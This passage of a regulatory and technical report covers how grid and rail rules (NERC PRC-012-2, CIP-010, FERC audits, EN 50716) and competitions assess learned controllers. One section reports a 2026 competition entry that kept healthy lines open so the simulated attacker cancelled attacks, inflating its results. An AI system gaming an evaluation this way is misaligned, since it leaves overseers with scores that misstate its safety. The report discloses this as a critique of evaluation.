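PRC-012-2 also requires checks after a scheme enters service:

| Check | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis after the scheme acts, or fails to act when expected | Owner | 120 days, unless the coordinator agrees otherwise |
| Plan to correct a deficiency | Owner | Six full calendar months after notice or discovery of the deficiency |
| Evaluation of whether the scheme still suits the grid | Planning coordinator | At least every five full calendar years |
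| Functional test | Owner | At least every six full calendar years, or 12 for limited-impact schemes |

NERC requires the five-year evaluation because changes in the grid's layout or operating conditions can make a scheme less effective or alter how it interacts with other schemes. The planning coordinator may do the evaluation sooner if the grid has changed materially. The coordinator studies the scheme in a model of the wider network but does not repeat the equipment review.

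The functional test checks that the scheme detects the state of the grid, processes it correctly and acts in time, using the settings and logic in service at the time. The owner can test the scheme in segments, and a real operation can count as a test. This is a sensible way to find a broken communication link or a faulty controller, but it is weaker evidence for a learned model, because a model that gives the expected results for the known grid states tested may still fail on others.

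The intervals are also long. An owner that retrained its scheme every month, without treating this as a functional modification, could put 60 versions into service between two evaluations and 72 between two functional tests. Treating every retraining as a modification could instead delay evaluation, because NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* (2016) gives a functionally modified scheme five full calendar years from its new approval before its first evaluation is due. An owner that retrained every year might claim that each approval restarted the five years, although this is doubtful because the basic duty is to evaluate every scheme at least once in five years.

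Correcting a fault can take about 14 months, not counting the engineering work: 120 days for the owner to discover a deficiency after a bad operation, six months for the owner to write a correction plan, and four months for the coordinator to review the modified scheme. The coordinator may limit how the grid operates until the owner has fixed the scheme.

Utilities reached the first of these deadlines only recently. Texas RE (2025), one of NERC's regional bodies, gave 1 January 2026 as the date for the first five-year evaluations. Counting from the same start date, the first six-year functional tests are due at the start of 2027.

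### What a configuration baseline records

CIP-010 covers a wider range of equipment than PRC-012 but asks a narrower question. Under the version auditors currently apply, CIP-010-4, a utility must keep a baseline configuration for each computer system in the high and medium risk categories, or for groups of them. The baseline records:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial and open-source software that someone intentionally installed, with versions
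- custom software
- network ports that other machines can reach
- security patches

The utility must authorise and document any change that departs from this baseline. It must identify beforehand which security controls the change could affect, and verify afterwards that they still work. For high-risk systems, it must also test the change first, normally in a separate environment, and check for unauthorised departures from the baseline at least every 35 days.

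CIP-010 would make an unreviewed change like the one behind AT&T's 2024 outage harder to miss, but its security checks do not show whether a model's outputs are good. If a vendor includes a new model in a numbered software release, the version in the baseline changes and the utility has to follow CIP-010's process. The utility could confirm that passwords, logging and network protections still work, yet install a model that is worse at predicting overloads than the one it replaces.

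Sometimes the change process would not start at all, because a vendor might replace only the file of weights and leave the program's version number unchanged. FERC staff reminded utilities in 2024 that baselines must include all intentionally installed software, but a utility might regard the weights as data. The gap is wider if the model runs on the vendor's servers and the utility has only a program that sends questions and displays answers. The vendor can then change the model without changing any item in the utility's baseline. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that such an update can alter the recommendation an operator sees without entering the utility's change process.

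For now, restrictions on cloud computing make this less likely for the grid's most important control systems. *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (Troutman Energy Report, 2025) covers FERC's 2025 findings, including the limits on running high- and medium-risk systems in the cloud. NERC has a project on the risks of third-party cloud services, but in August 2026 Texas RE still listed it at the informal comment stage. If new rules make cloud systems easier to use, they will also need to address models that change on a third party's computers.

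### What FERC found in 2026

FERC staff's *2026 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits*, published on 13 October 2026, covers audits of several companies between October 2025 and September 2026. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, the companies met most of the mandatory requirements, but some security risks and possible violations remained.

One of the three lessons is about AI, which FERC calls "super intelligence". FERC uses the term for ordinary tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Auditors found companies increasingly using such tools in network environments that the CIP standards cover. The companies generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access to grid systems and to sensitive information about those systems.

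FERC staff linked the finding to the parts of CIP-004 that govern who may have access, how companies review and revoke it, and how they protect information. A company can use these rules to check which documents an AI assistant can read, which account it uses and whether it can send commands. But the rules control only what the assistant can access, and a new model with the same permissions can give different advice.

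FERC also described two cases in which generation companies each rated their own control systems as low risk, although an affiliate or shared contractor monitored and controlled several companies' plants from one place. The combined generation was large enough for the medium category. FERC did not attribute this to AI, but the same could happen with a learned controller that a contractor runs for many small plants. If every owner considered only its own plant, nobody would apply CIP-010's baseline rules to the controller, because low-risk systems are exempt from them.

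FERC also found that a company had operated new generating equipment above the registration threshold for more than a year before registering. The company had not recognised that the rule applied to it, and had not assessed the equipment under the CIP standards before registering. Audits after the fact depend on companies recognising which rules apply to them.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* proposes that utilities reconsider their approval of an AI tool after certain events, including new permissions, new data connections, features switched on by the vendor, the removal of a human approval step, and a new model version. For a model change, the utility would record the provider, the model identifier and date, the release notes, its own validation results, and its decision on whether to return to the old version. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities on compliance and may benefit if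 they adopt more procedures, but most of this would take little work to record. Validation would be harder, because the utility would need its own test cases and would have to decide what result is good enough.

### The operator's final say

In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, which the American Public Power Association summarised. The paper describes growing interest in these tools as the grid becomes more complex, and states that the human operator should have the final say.

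This safeguard is reasonable for a tool that suggests moving load from one line to another in the next half hour, for example, because the operator can compare the suggestion with other displays, run a conventional study or ignore it. It is much less useful for a remedial action scheme, which exists because some faults develop too quickly for anyone to intervene. People have to exercise their judgement earlier for such a scheme, when they decide what it may do and approve it.

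Operators may also be slow to notice that a tool has become worse. Suppose an operator receives 20 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, so a mistake appears about every 50 days. If an update makes one in 200 wrong, a mistake will appear about every ten days. Even if every mistake is obvious, the operator might need weeks to suspect that the tool has changed, and by then the vendor may have updated the model again. An operator with the final say can stop a bad recommendation they recognise, but relying on this is not a good way to test a new version.

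### Are the existing rules enough?

The best argument for relying on existing standards is that many of them govern effects on the grid, whatever the technology. A remedial action scheme must not cause a cascade, whether it uses relays, hand-written code or a neural network. Such standards give engineers a way to limit the damage from a model they can't fully explain. NERC also doesn't have to write a separate standard for each new technique, which might be out of date before it took effect. The 2026 audits offer some support, since auditors found that companies generally controlled AI tools with access rules that NERC had not written for AI.

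However, that evidence mostly concerns office assistants and information access. Learned controllers have so far appeared mainly in competitions and a few field trials, so auditors have had little chance to see how well the rules work for these controllers.

The opposing argument is that a model update may not trigger the rules. CIP-010 is triggered by changes to recorded software, ports and patches, CIP-004 by changes in access, and PRC-012-2 by functional modifications. A vendor can change a model's behaviour without changing its permissions or anything in the baseline, and an owner may be able to argue that retraining is not a functional modification. In that case, the next required check on a learned remedial action scheme could be years away, unless the scheme acted or failed to act when expected.

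The existing rules look fairly strong when a utility first installs a learned remedial action scheme, but weak when it later updates the model or uses learned controllers that PRC-012-2 doesn't cover. Two modest changes would close much of the gap. NERC could state that new weights count as a change of logic unless the owner shows, on an agreed set of faults, that the scheme's decisions remain acceptable. It could also require baselines to include a model identifier and, for models on the utility's own equipment, a digital fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint would reveal that the model had changed, though not whether the new one was better or worse. For hosted models, a utility would have to rely on a contract requiring the vendor to announce updates.

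Proving that a model's decisions remain acceptable would still be hard. Serious grid faults are rare, so most test cases would have to come from simulation.

### NIST's planned profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on guidance that could help with this. In April, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined a plan to adapt NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to power grids and other essential services. The profile would help operators choose risk management practices and tell developers and suppliers what they require.

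Several examples in the plan address behaviour more directly than the CIP standards do. A plant monitoring system detects when its environment has moved outside "verified regions of validity", in effect a check on whether the system has left its operating domain. Robots have deterministic fail-safe controllers, a form of runtime guard, and optimisers degrade gracefully and alert their supervisors when conditions worsen. Sheh and Stanley also mention AI bills of materials, which list the models and other components in a system and could supply the model information that a CIP-010 baseline lacks.

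The plan emphasises rigorous testing and infrastructure's need for deterministic behaviour, but determinism is not enough for a learned controller. A frozen network can give the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same input. The plan's more demanding example is an AI system for maintaining grid stability with verifiable performance guarantees, but it doesn't explain how a developer would provide those guarantees.

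NIST has not yet turned these examples into detailed recommendations. Its *Concept Note* page for the profile, last updated on 7 April 2026, has the plan and an invitation to join a feedback group, but no draft. The finished profile would be guidance, and no part of it would bind utilities unless NERC put that part in a standard and FERC approved the standard. PRC-012-2 took effect more than four and a half years after NERC's board adopted it.

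## Learned grid controllers: competition results and field trials

Most of the evidence that a learned controller could run part of a power grid comes from simulation, much of it from a single series of competitions. There is less evidence from control rooms, and it mainly concerns tools that advise an operator.

### Keeping a grid within its limits

Every power line has a thermal limit. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and protection equipment may disconnect it before it suffers damage. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines, which may overload in turn, and a few such disconnections can cause a blackout. Operators must also keep voltages within a safe range and match generation to demand.

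Operators can relieve an overloaded line by ordering some power plants to produce more and others less, which is called redispatch, or by curtailing wind and solar output, but both cost money. Operators can also change the grid's topology to reroute power at almost no cost, by switching a line in or out or by splitting a substation so that some of its lines no longer connect directly to the others.

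Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that conventional optimisation struggles with the number of possible grid topologies and that operators often rely on experience instead. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network, to find out whether reinforcement learning could do better.

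### The 2020 competition

Competitors submit a program, called an agent, that controls a simulated grid. RTE's simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step it calculates the flow on every line and disconnects any line that has been overloaded for too long. The run ends if any customers lose power. An agent can simulate an action's effects before taking it, but has no advance information about which line will fail next.

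*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analysed the larger of the two 2020 competitions, in which agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions. Each agent was tested on 24 hidden week-long scenarios. An immediate blackout scored −100, lasting as long as an agent that did nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. An agent could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs, but none did.

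The competition had two tracks. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents faced unfamiliar shares of renewable energy. A team from the technology company Baidu, which had no expertise in power systems, won both, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06 respectively.

These scores involved many blackouts. There were nine robustness weeks, out of 24, and seven adaptability weeks that no agent finished. Marot and colleagues considered two of the nine nearly impossible with the controls available, three of the seven infeasible from the start, and the rest hard but possible. All seven unfinished adaptability weeks had high shares of renewables (27% or 32%), and the higher share was slightly outside the 10–30% range of the training data.

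The winning Baidu agent performed unevenly during one December week. At six in the morning, the opponent disconnected a very high-voltage line that supplied much of one region. The agent made 20 changes over the next four hours, sometimes in sequences of three to five that were too complex for human operators to analyse easily, and it was the only agent to survive. It then failed after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a person could probably have handled. They concluded that AI was better suited to assisting operators than to replacing them.

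### How much of the work was learned

All of the top ten agents in each track simulated actions before choosing one. They also followed hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while every line was well below its limit and reconnecting a lost line as soon as the simulator allowed. In a typical design, the agent used its learned model only when a line was close to overloading. The model produced a shortlist of actions, the simulator predicted the result of each, and the agent took the one that left the lines least loaded.

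Programs with no learned model have come close to the winners. In the adaptability track, a program that ran simulations over a fixed list of 200 switching actions came second with 49.32 points, less than two behind Baidu. The survey by van der Sar and colleagues shows similar results in other years:

| Competition | Winning approach | A simpler rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Two joint winners, both learned; one acted without simulating first | Not described |
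| 2021 | Baidu's 2020 model with added rules and emergency actions | Second place simulated 208 actions and took the best |
| 2022 | Learned search based on AlphaZero, a game-playing method, plus a redispatch optimiser | Second and third places used no learning |

The team that came second in 2022 had also tried reinforcement learning but couldn't improve its results. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) later ran several agents on the 2022 test weeks. A greedy search, which simulates the available actions and takes the one with the best immediate result, scored about 38, while earlier learned agents scored between 37 and 42. The best learned agent typically survived for 4.4 days, compared with 3.5 days for the greedy search and 19 hours for doing nothing.

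Still, learning did help some teams. Huawei's hand-guided agent scored 40 to 45 in 2020, and reinforcement learning brought it close to 50. Training under the right conditions mattered even more. An agent from an earlier competition that year, which had no opponent, scored 58.21 under its original conditions. The same model scored only 19.10 once an opponent began cutting lines, because it was working outside its operating domain. Baidu's later agent, trained against the opponent, scored 71.21 and 61.05 on the same two tests.

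The learned part of the controller usually only suggests actions, and conventional software calculates what each one would do. An assessor can examine that calculation without understanding the neural network's weights, but this doesn't help if the model leaves every good action off its shortlist.

### A 2026 entry that gamed the attacks

The most recent competition took place in 2026 as part of AI4REALNET, an EU research project, and used a grid with 118 buses (connection points) and 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that ranked among the top five and finished 189 of the 208 test weeks. The controller gets candidate actions from optimisation and from lists of useful switching actions, and chooses among them by simulating each one ten minutes ahead rather than by using a learned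 decision rule.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned components in three places. A model that proposed extra actions made no measurable difference, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-designed ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They point out that these results apply to the models they tried and not to learned control in general.

The controller's most useful component was an existing optimiser that adjusts generation and storage. The full controller finished 706 of 764 practice weeks, but only 631 without the optimiser. The optimiser alone finished 70, fewer than the 152 finished by an agent that did nothing. It often requested changes that the generators couldn't make. In the full controller, a simulation checked its proposals before they were used. The other components also contributed, so the check doesn't explain the whole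 difference between 70 and 706, but the result suggests that an unreliable source of proposals can be useful if a good check screens them.

Another component took advantage of the competition's rules. The simulated opponent cancelled an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions when the grid was lightly loaded. There were 62 attacks over the practice weeks, compared with 2,378 when the team stopped the controller from opening those lines.

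The trick affected the number of attacks far more than the number of blackouts, since the controller still finished 679 weeks when it didn't use the trick. But on a real grid, removing healthy lines leaves less spare capacity, and a real attacker or storm could hit a different line. The controller also opened these lines without first simulating whether this was safe. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclosed all this, but the leaderboard did not show that the entry had avoided most of the attacks it was supposed to withstand.

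The score is also a poor guide to safety because it combines survival with operating costs and the use of renewables. The same controller finished 184 weeks in the validation phase and 189 in the final test, but its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. A regulator concerned about blackouts would need the number of failures as well as the score.

### From simulated weeks to a real grid

Nineteen failures in 208 weeks is about one every 11 weeks, which would be unacceptable on a real grid. This rate is not a forecast for real grids, however, because the competition's frequent attacks make it harder than ordinary operation, while other features make it easier, and it leaves out some of the reasons customers lose power.

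Grid2Op handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, rather than leaving them to the agent. The basic rules also don't require an agent to follow the N-1 standard, under which a grid must remain secure after the loss of any single component. The opponent encourages agents to prepare for such losses, but surviving the attacks that occur is a weaker requirement than being ready for every possible one. The agent also controls the whole grid, although Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) note in *MARL2Grid-TR* that real grid control is often decentralised.

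The agents' checks may also be more accurate in the competition than they would be in a control room, because an agent tests its actions with much the same physical model that determines their results. A real operator's model may contain a wrong line rating or not yet show that someone has opened a switch, and some actions would then pass a simulated check that they should have failed.

### A voltage controller that needed two settings

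*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Grid Mind, a learned controller that adjusts the voltage settings of generators. Two employees of State Grid Jiangsu, a Chinese power company, contributed ideas to the work. The paper reported that Grid Mind performed satisfactorily in simulation and described plans to test it on larger grids.

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment on a standard 14-bus grid. The controller had to keep voltages between 0.95 and 1.05 times their nominal value. But even with demand at 120% of normal, the lowest voltage was about 1.01 times nominal, so the controller never had to deal with low voltage. It had learned two sets of generator settings that between them worked in every scenario, and an engineer could have written both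 by hand.

The controller met its target, but its success rate on this test is weak evidence that it can respond to changing conditions. A comparison with fixed settings would have exposed the problem, because if those also pass every scenario, the scenarios are too easy to show the value of a learned controller.

### TenneT's tool for the evening before

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has put a related tool into a real control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe software that suggests substation changes for the next day. Its first version covered nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid where new solar parks were causing congestion. It works in several stages:

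1. A fast approximate calculation estimates the flows for every allowed topology at each time of day, including after the loss of any single component.
2. A filter keeps topologies that stay within limits for long periods.
3. A search finds good sequences of topologies for the whole day, balancing lower flows against fewer switching operations.
4. The software selects 20 to 30 varied plans and checks them with the full simulator that TenneT already uses in operation.
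5. An operator compares the plans on a dashboard and decides what to do.

Operators do this work the evening before, so the process can take an hour. The tool relies on search and optimisation and contains no model fitted to data, so it is not a learning-enabled controller, although TenneT calls it AI. It also only advises operators. According to Viebahn and colleagues, its plans were significantly better than both making no changes and the strategies operators already knew.

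Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Every operator completed the 11 set tasks, though some needed help, and the average performance score was 90 out of 100. Trust was lower, at 69. Three operators also rated the tool's usability at 92 and reported almost no workload, but the researchers had chosen two of the three for their strong performance on the earlier tasks.

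The study shows that operators can use the tool, a requirement for any advisory system. It did not include a case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it can't show whether operators would notice a mistake. Their ability to do so is central to any approval that relies on human review. The researchers could test it by inserting a few plans with known faults and counting how many the operators reject.

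Viebahn and colleagues describe the use of AI-based advice in transmission control rooms as still at an early stage. The Texas grid operator ERCOT listed its uses of machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025). One tool forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and another detects unusual market prices, but neither controls the grid.

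### What control rooms want from a new tool

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on machine learning in grid operation in 2022. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises the group's work, which included a survey of 109 people from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. The group chose five applications for closer study, based on their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable output, assessing grid stability, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and managing congestion. Most of these applications inform decisions but do not carry them out.

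The group also asked five system operators and one vendor how AI could improve existing processes without weakening what already works. CIGRE warns that people who oversee fewer decisions may understand less about the effects of the automated ones. An operator who rarely manages congestion by hand may be poorly prepared to take over when the software fails.

Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, give more specific requirements for a US national laboratory. They write that control-room staff accept a new tool only if it

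- addresses a real problem, now or in the foreseeable future
- is accurate enough to earn their trust
- resolves the problem efficiently and without ambiguity
- presents a clear message
- is maintainable, because control rooms need their tools at all hours
- lets people take manual control if it malfunctions.

This list is based on its authors' decades of control-room experience, not a survey, but it is a useful test of the competition agents. Their scores reflect accuracy and efficiency but show little about maintenance or handover. The 2021 competition did address handover by rewarding agents that raised an alarm in good time before a failure. It also limited how often they could do so, since an operator would soon ignore constant alarms.

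### AI4REALNET's evaluation method

The AI4REALNET project aims to evaluate these human concerns and technical performance together. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its participants include RTE and TenneT. It covers power grids, railways and air traffic control, using Grid2Op and two similar simulators, Flatland and BlueSky. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* announced a competition for each of the three fields in 2026.

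CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an EU summary of the project's progress, describes three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI. The project's evaluation method uses 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. The indicators include measures of the software's reliability and efficiency and of users' workload and trust. Programs called perturbation agents imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the evaluators measure how much performance falls and how well it recovers.

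*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this kind of measurement on a 14-bus grid. With one perturbation agent active, the controller survived about 95% as long as it did undisturbed. The percentage is useful for comparing disturbances, but operators also need the actual survival times, because a controller that always fails after a day would score 100% if disturbances didn't make it fail sooner.

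The project is also developing ways to predict when an agent is about to fail. A reliable warning would give an operator time to take over, which matters more than an explanation afterwards. In *AINETUS*, a presentation of the project's software, Bessa (2026) states that humans remain accountable even as AI becomes essential for decision support. The work was still in development in February 2026, and the partners planned to integrate the components on a computer at RTE that April.

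Much of this evidence comes from a small group. Marot led the CIGRE working group and the analysis of RTE's 2020 competition. Bessa coordinates AI4REALNET and was the working group's secretary. Viebahn helped analyse the competition and helped develop and evaluate TenneT's tool. They know the problem unusually well, but approving unsupervised control would require assessors who had not helped build the systems or the tests.

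### What unsupervised control would require

Dalrymple (2025) argues in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that "probably safe" is not good enough for a power grid and that AI controllers need mathematical guarantees. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours and caused at least eight deaths, which shows why the standard should be high. A guarantee would still depend on the accuracy of the grid model behind it, so operators would also need evidence from the real network.

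A simulator can provide enough test time. To show with 95% confidence that a controller causes less than one blackout in ten years, a grid operator would need about 30 years without a blackout by the $3/n$ rule, or some 1,560 simulated weeks. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller used 17,384 seconds of computing time for 208 weeks. At that speed, its decisions for 1,560 weeks would take about 36 hours, not counting the simulator's own calculations. It is harder to make those weeks representative, with realistic faults, voltage control and errors in the grid model, and to ensure that the controller can't exploit a quirk in the rules.

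Next, the controller could run in shadow mode on the operator's own grid. This would be more informative than on a mobile network, because engineers can calculate fairly well how power would have flowed in a topology the controller proposed but nobody used. They could also compare its proposals with what the operators did, and examine cases where it proposed nothing and an overload followed.

A supervised trial should record every recommendation, whether the operator accepted it, and what happened. If operators reject one recommendation in 50 because it is dangerous, the grid may run perfectly throughout the trial, but the records would show that the controller is unfit to act alone. Results that count only overloads or money saved would hide this, because they measure the operator and the controller together.

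Before anyone removes the operator, conventional software should check each action against the N-1 standard and block any that fail. The controller's list of actions should be short enough to test thoroughly, as it is for TenneT's nine substations. Protection relays would remain as a last defence, but they protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can spread an overload to other lines.

The check also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action. TenneT's operators prefer to keep all their substations unsplit if they can, but this default is not always safe. Viebahn and colleagues give the example of a day when it would have left the grid overloaded for many hours if a component had failed. On such a day, somebody or something would still have to find a better action than returning to the default.

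## The driverless regional train: building a safety case for a learned model

A train has a simpler fallback than a power grid because it can usually stop. Without a driver, the harder task is deciding when to stop. On an open line, this means spotting people, fallen trees and cars on the track ahead. From January 2022 to March 2025, the German research project safe.trAIn worked on a safety case for learned models that detect such obstacles. Assessors within the project considered the method promising but found that the detector was not good enough for its intended use.

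### Who watches the track

Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, a Siemens presentation of the project, describes the grades of automation (GoA) that the rail industry uses:

| Grade | How the train runs | Who or what looks for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 1 | A driver controls it, and equipment supervises the driver | The driver |
| GoA 2 | It runs automatically after the driver starts it | The driver |
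| GoA 3 | It runs automatically without a driver | An automatic system |
| GoA 4 | It runs automatically without any staff on board | An automatic system |

Driverless metros have been running for more than ten years. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß point out in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on safe.trAIn, that these metros run only in controlled, closed environments. A regional train may encounter a trespasser or a landslide. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* calls a looming shortage of drivers a key motive for developing autonomous trains.

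German operating rules require drivers to watch the line, signals, level crossings and overhead wires for irregularities that could endanger the train. A driver uses common sense to judge what counts as an irregularity, but engineers have to specify what size of object software must detect, at what distance and in what light. Hand-written rules can't fully describe a person on the track, and Zeller assumes that detection requires machine learning.

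According to TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, the project required a detection range of 600 metres. To stop within that distance from 120 km/h, a train has to decelerate at about 0.93 m/s², even if it starts braking immediately. With a shorter range, it would have to brake harder or travel more slowly.

### From railway law to software

The AI Act leaves the evidence for train controllers to rail law for now, so a company that wants to run such a train has to satisfy several layers of rail rules:

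- **Regulation 402/2013**, the common safety method, covers the risk to the railway as a whole and requires the independent assessment described earlier.
- **EN 50126** sets out the safety work over a system's life, from the first definition of the system and its hazards to operation.
- **EN 50129** prescribes the structure of the safety case.
- **EN 50716** covers software development. It was published in 2023 as the successor to EN 50128.

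The final report of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (Röhrig, 2025), concludes that the regulation and the standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply unchanged to the functions of the whole train, even if some components use AI.

EN 50716 rates development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). It makes no recommendation for or against AI and machine learning at "basic integrity", the grade below SIL 1, but marks them "NR", not recommended, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its stated reason is that there is still no generally accepted, proven way to verify and validate them. A developer therefore can't avoid the "NR" rating by aiming for SIL 1 instead of a higher level.

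Röhrig explains that "not recommended" still allows a developer to use AI with a justification specific to the application. However, the developer would also fail to meet many of the standard's other requirements, which call for particular activities and documents. Guidance from elsewhere, such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, could fill some of the gaps, but the developer would have to prove in each case that the borrowed measures are effective enough for the SIL.

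The project examined more than 80 standards, drafts and other sources. Meller and colleagues found that there was too little practical experience with most of them to show how to apply them at a given SIL. *Safe.trAIn*, the final report of the German standards institute DIN (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), likewise reports finding no concrete standards or established development processes for AI-based perception.

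### How good is good enough?

Regulation 402/2013 allows three grounds for accepting a risk, but two of them, codes of practice and comparison with a reference system, offer little help for a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find that no code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning and that metros are too protected to serve as the reference system. The rail industry is therefore considering using the human driver instead.

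Drivers' performance is hard to quantify. Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 estimate that drivers fail 1% of the time. Thomas and Conrad mention a simple assumption of one error per 1,000 hours, which would lead to comparatively strict targets. They also mention a 2024 study in which drivers could prevent only 30% of collisions, even in good visibility. These figures measure different things. A driver who rarely makes errors may still fail to prevent most collisions, because a driver can notice a person promptly and be unable to stop in time.

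Safe.trAIn set its target per encounter rather than per hour, because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. The system may miss at most 1% of the obstacles it encounters. Engineers call this share the probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the project equated it with a common measure of detectors:

$$\text{PFD} = 1 - \text{recall}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{obstacles detected}}{\text{obstacles detected} + \text{obstacles missed}}.$$

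The project derived the 1% limit from event trees, which trace how an initial event can develop into an accident, and treated the limit as equivalent to SIL 2. If each train in a fleet of 100 met one dangerous obstacle a year, the system could miss one of those obstacles a year and still comply. Not every miss would kill someone, because a person may leave the track in time.

The project's partners disagreed somewhat about the support for this figure. Meller and colleagues consider that an earlier German study of automated trains, ATO-Risk, confirmed the SIL 2 target, but Röhrig found that the study's risk analysis could not be fully transferred. ATO-Risk gave credit for safety barriers that staff check periodically. These checks can reveal a broken part, but a learned model's mistakes are mostly systematic and present from the start.

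### Dividing the task

Siemens launched safe.trAIn with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million, according to RAILTARGET's *Siemens and partners launch safe.trAIn research project on AI-based methodologies*. The partners limited the safety case to collisions with people and with objects heavy enough to hurt the passengers.

They then described the operating domain, including weather, light, geography and other traffic. The train might be allowed to run in clear weather and daylight, for example, but would have to slow down, get extra human supervision or stop running automatically in extreme weather or poor visibility. The research organisation Fraunhofer led work to turn this method into a published specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, according to *safe.trAIn*, the project's final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues. The project also produced a specification of terms, DIN DKE SPEC 99002,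 which VDE explains is meant to let manufacturers, operators and approval bodies use the same words for the same things.

Within the operating domain, the software divides the space ahead of the train into three zones. It monitors objects in the outer observation zone, prepares to react to objects in the warning zone, and reacts immediately to anything in the danger zone. To place these zones, it must find the track, which it does partly with a learned track detector. An error in the track detector could cause the software to wrongly place a person outside the danger zone, even if the person detector worked perfectly.

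The 1% target applies to the whole system, so each part can be less reliable if another part catches its mistakes. The design uses cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and combines learned detectors with conventional ones. Suppose a camera path and a lidar path each miss 10% of obstacles, independently. If the train brakes whenever either path reports an obstacle, the system misses 1% of obstacles. If it brakes only when both do, the system misses 19%, but the train also brakes for fewer false alarms. Meller and colleagues combined the two rules to balance safety against unnecessary stops.

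The 1% in this example holds only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, and the same person may be hard for both to detect. Siemens Mobility built prototypes that combined detectors, but Röhrig judged that the project had considered dissimilar paths without concretely implementing them. It was also unclear whether the combination performed better than the individual detectors.

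### An argument in the form of a tree

The partners followed the structure of EN 50129 in the safety case for the whole system and added material on AI. For the learned components, they used Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

They started from a list of 22 ways in which AI can undermine safety, including inaccurate labels, overfitting and data drift. For each one they wrote a goal, adapted it to the train, set a requirement that somebody could check, and chose a measurement. A branch on labels could look like this hypothetical one:

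- Goal: wrong labels do not hide dangerous failures of the person detector.
  - Subgoal: the test images contain very few unlabelled people.
    - Requirement: a second inspection finds at most one unlabelled person for every 1,000 labelled ones.
    - Evidence: the inspection records for this version of the test set.

The branch is relevant to the 1% target because a person who is neither labelled nor detected does not count as a miss, which makes recall look better than it is. Its weakest part is the threshold, because it is hard to calculate how much one missing label in 1,000 adds to the risk of an accident. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, acknowledge that a concern's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear, so experts have to use their judgement.

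### What the project measured in the models

The partners identified and implemented 20 metrics. One data-quality metric compares pairs of training examples. If two inputs are nearly identical but have very different labels, one label may be wrong, or the model may have to learn an unusually sharp boundary there. To test robustness, they generated images with different weather, brightness and noise, and with changes to individual objects, to see how these changes affected the models.

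Other methods tested whether a model gave the right answer for the right reason. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and the partners calculated how much the highlighted area overlapped with the real track. Another method, which looked for concepts inside a model, found both "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" in one layer, but with identical scores. Zeller took this as a sign that the model's obstacle category was responding to a context the two shared. Such a model might recognise obstacles in familiar surroundings and miss the same ones elsewhere.

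A runtime monitor for detecting objects outside the operating domain correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. But unfamiliar objects are hard to tell from harmless background, and a train that braked for every unfamiliar signal box would be of little use.

Zeller and Schnitzer report that suitable methods exist for many of the 22 concerns, but that the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of them:

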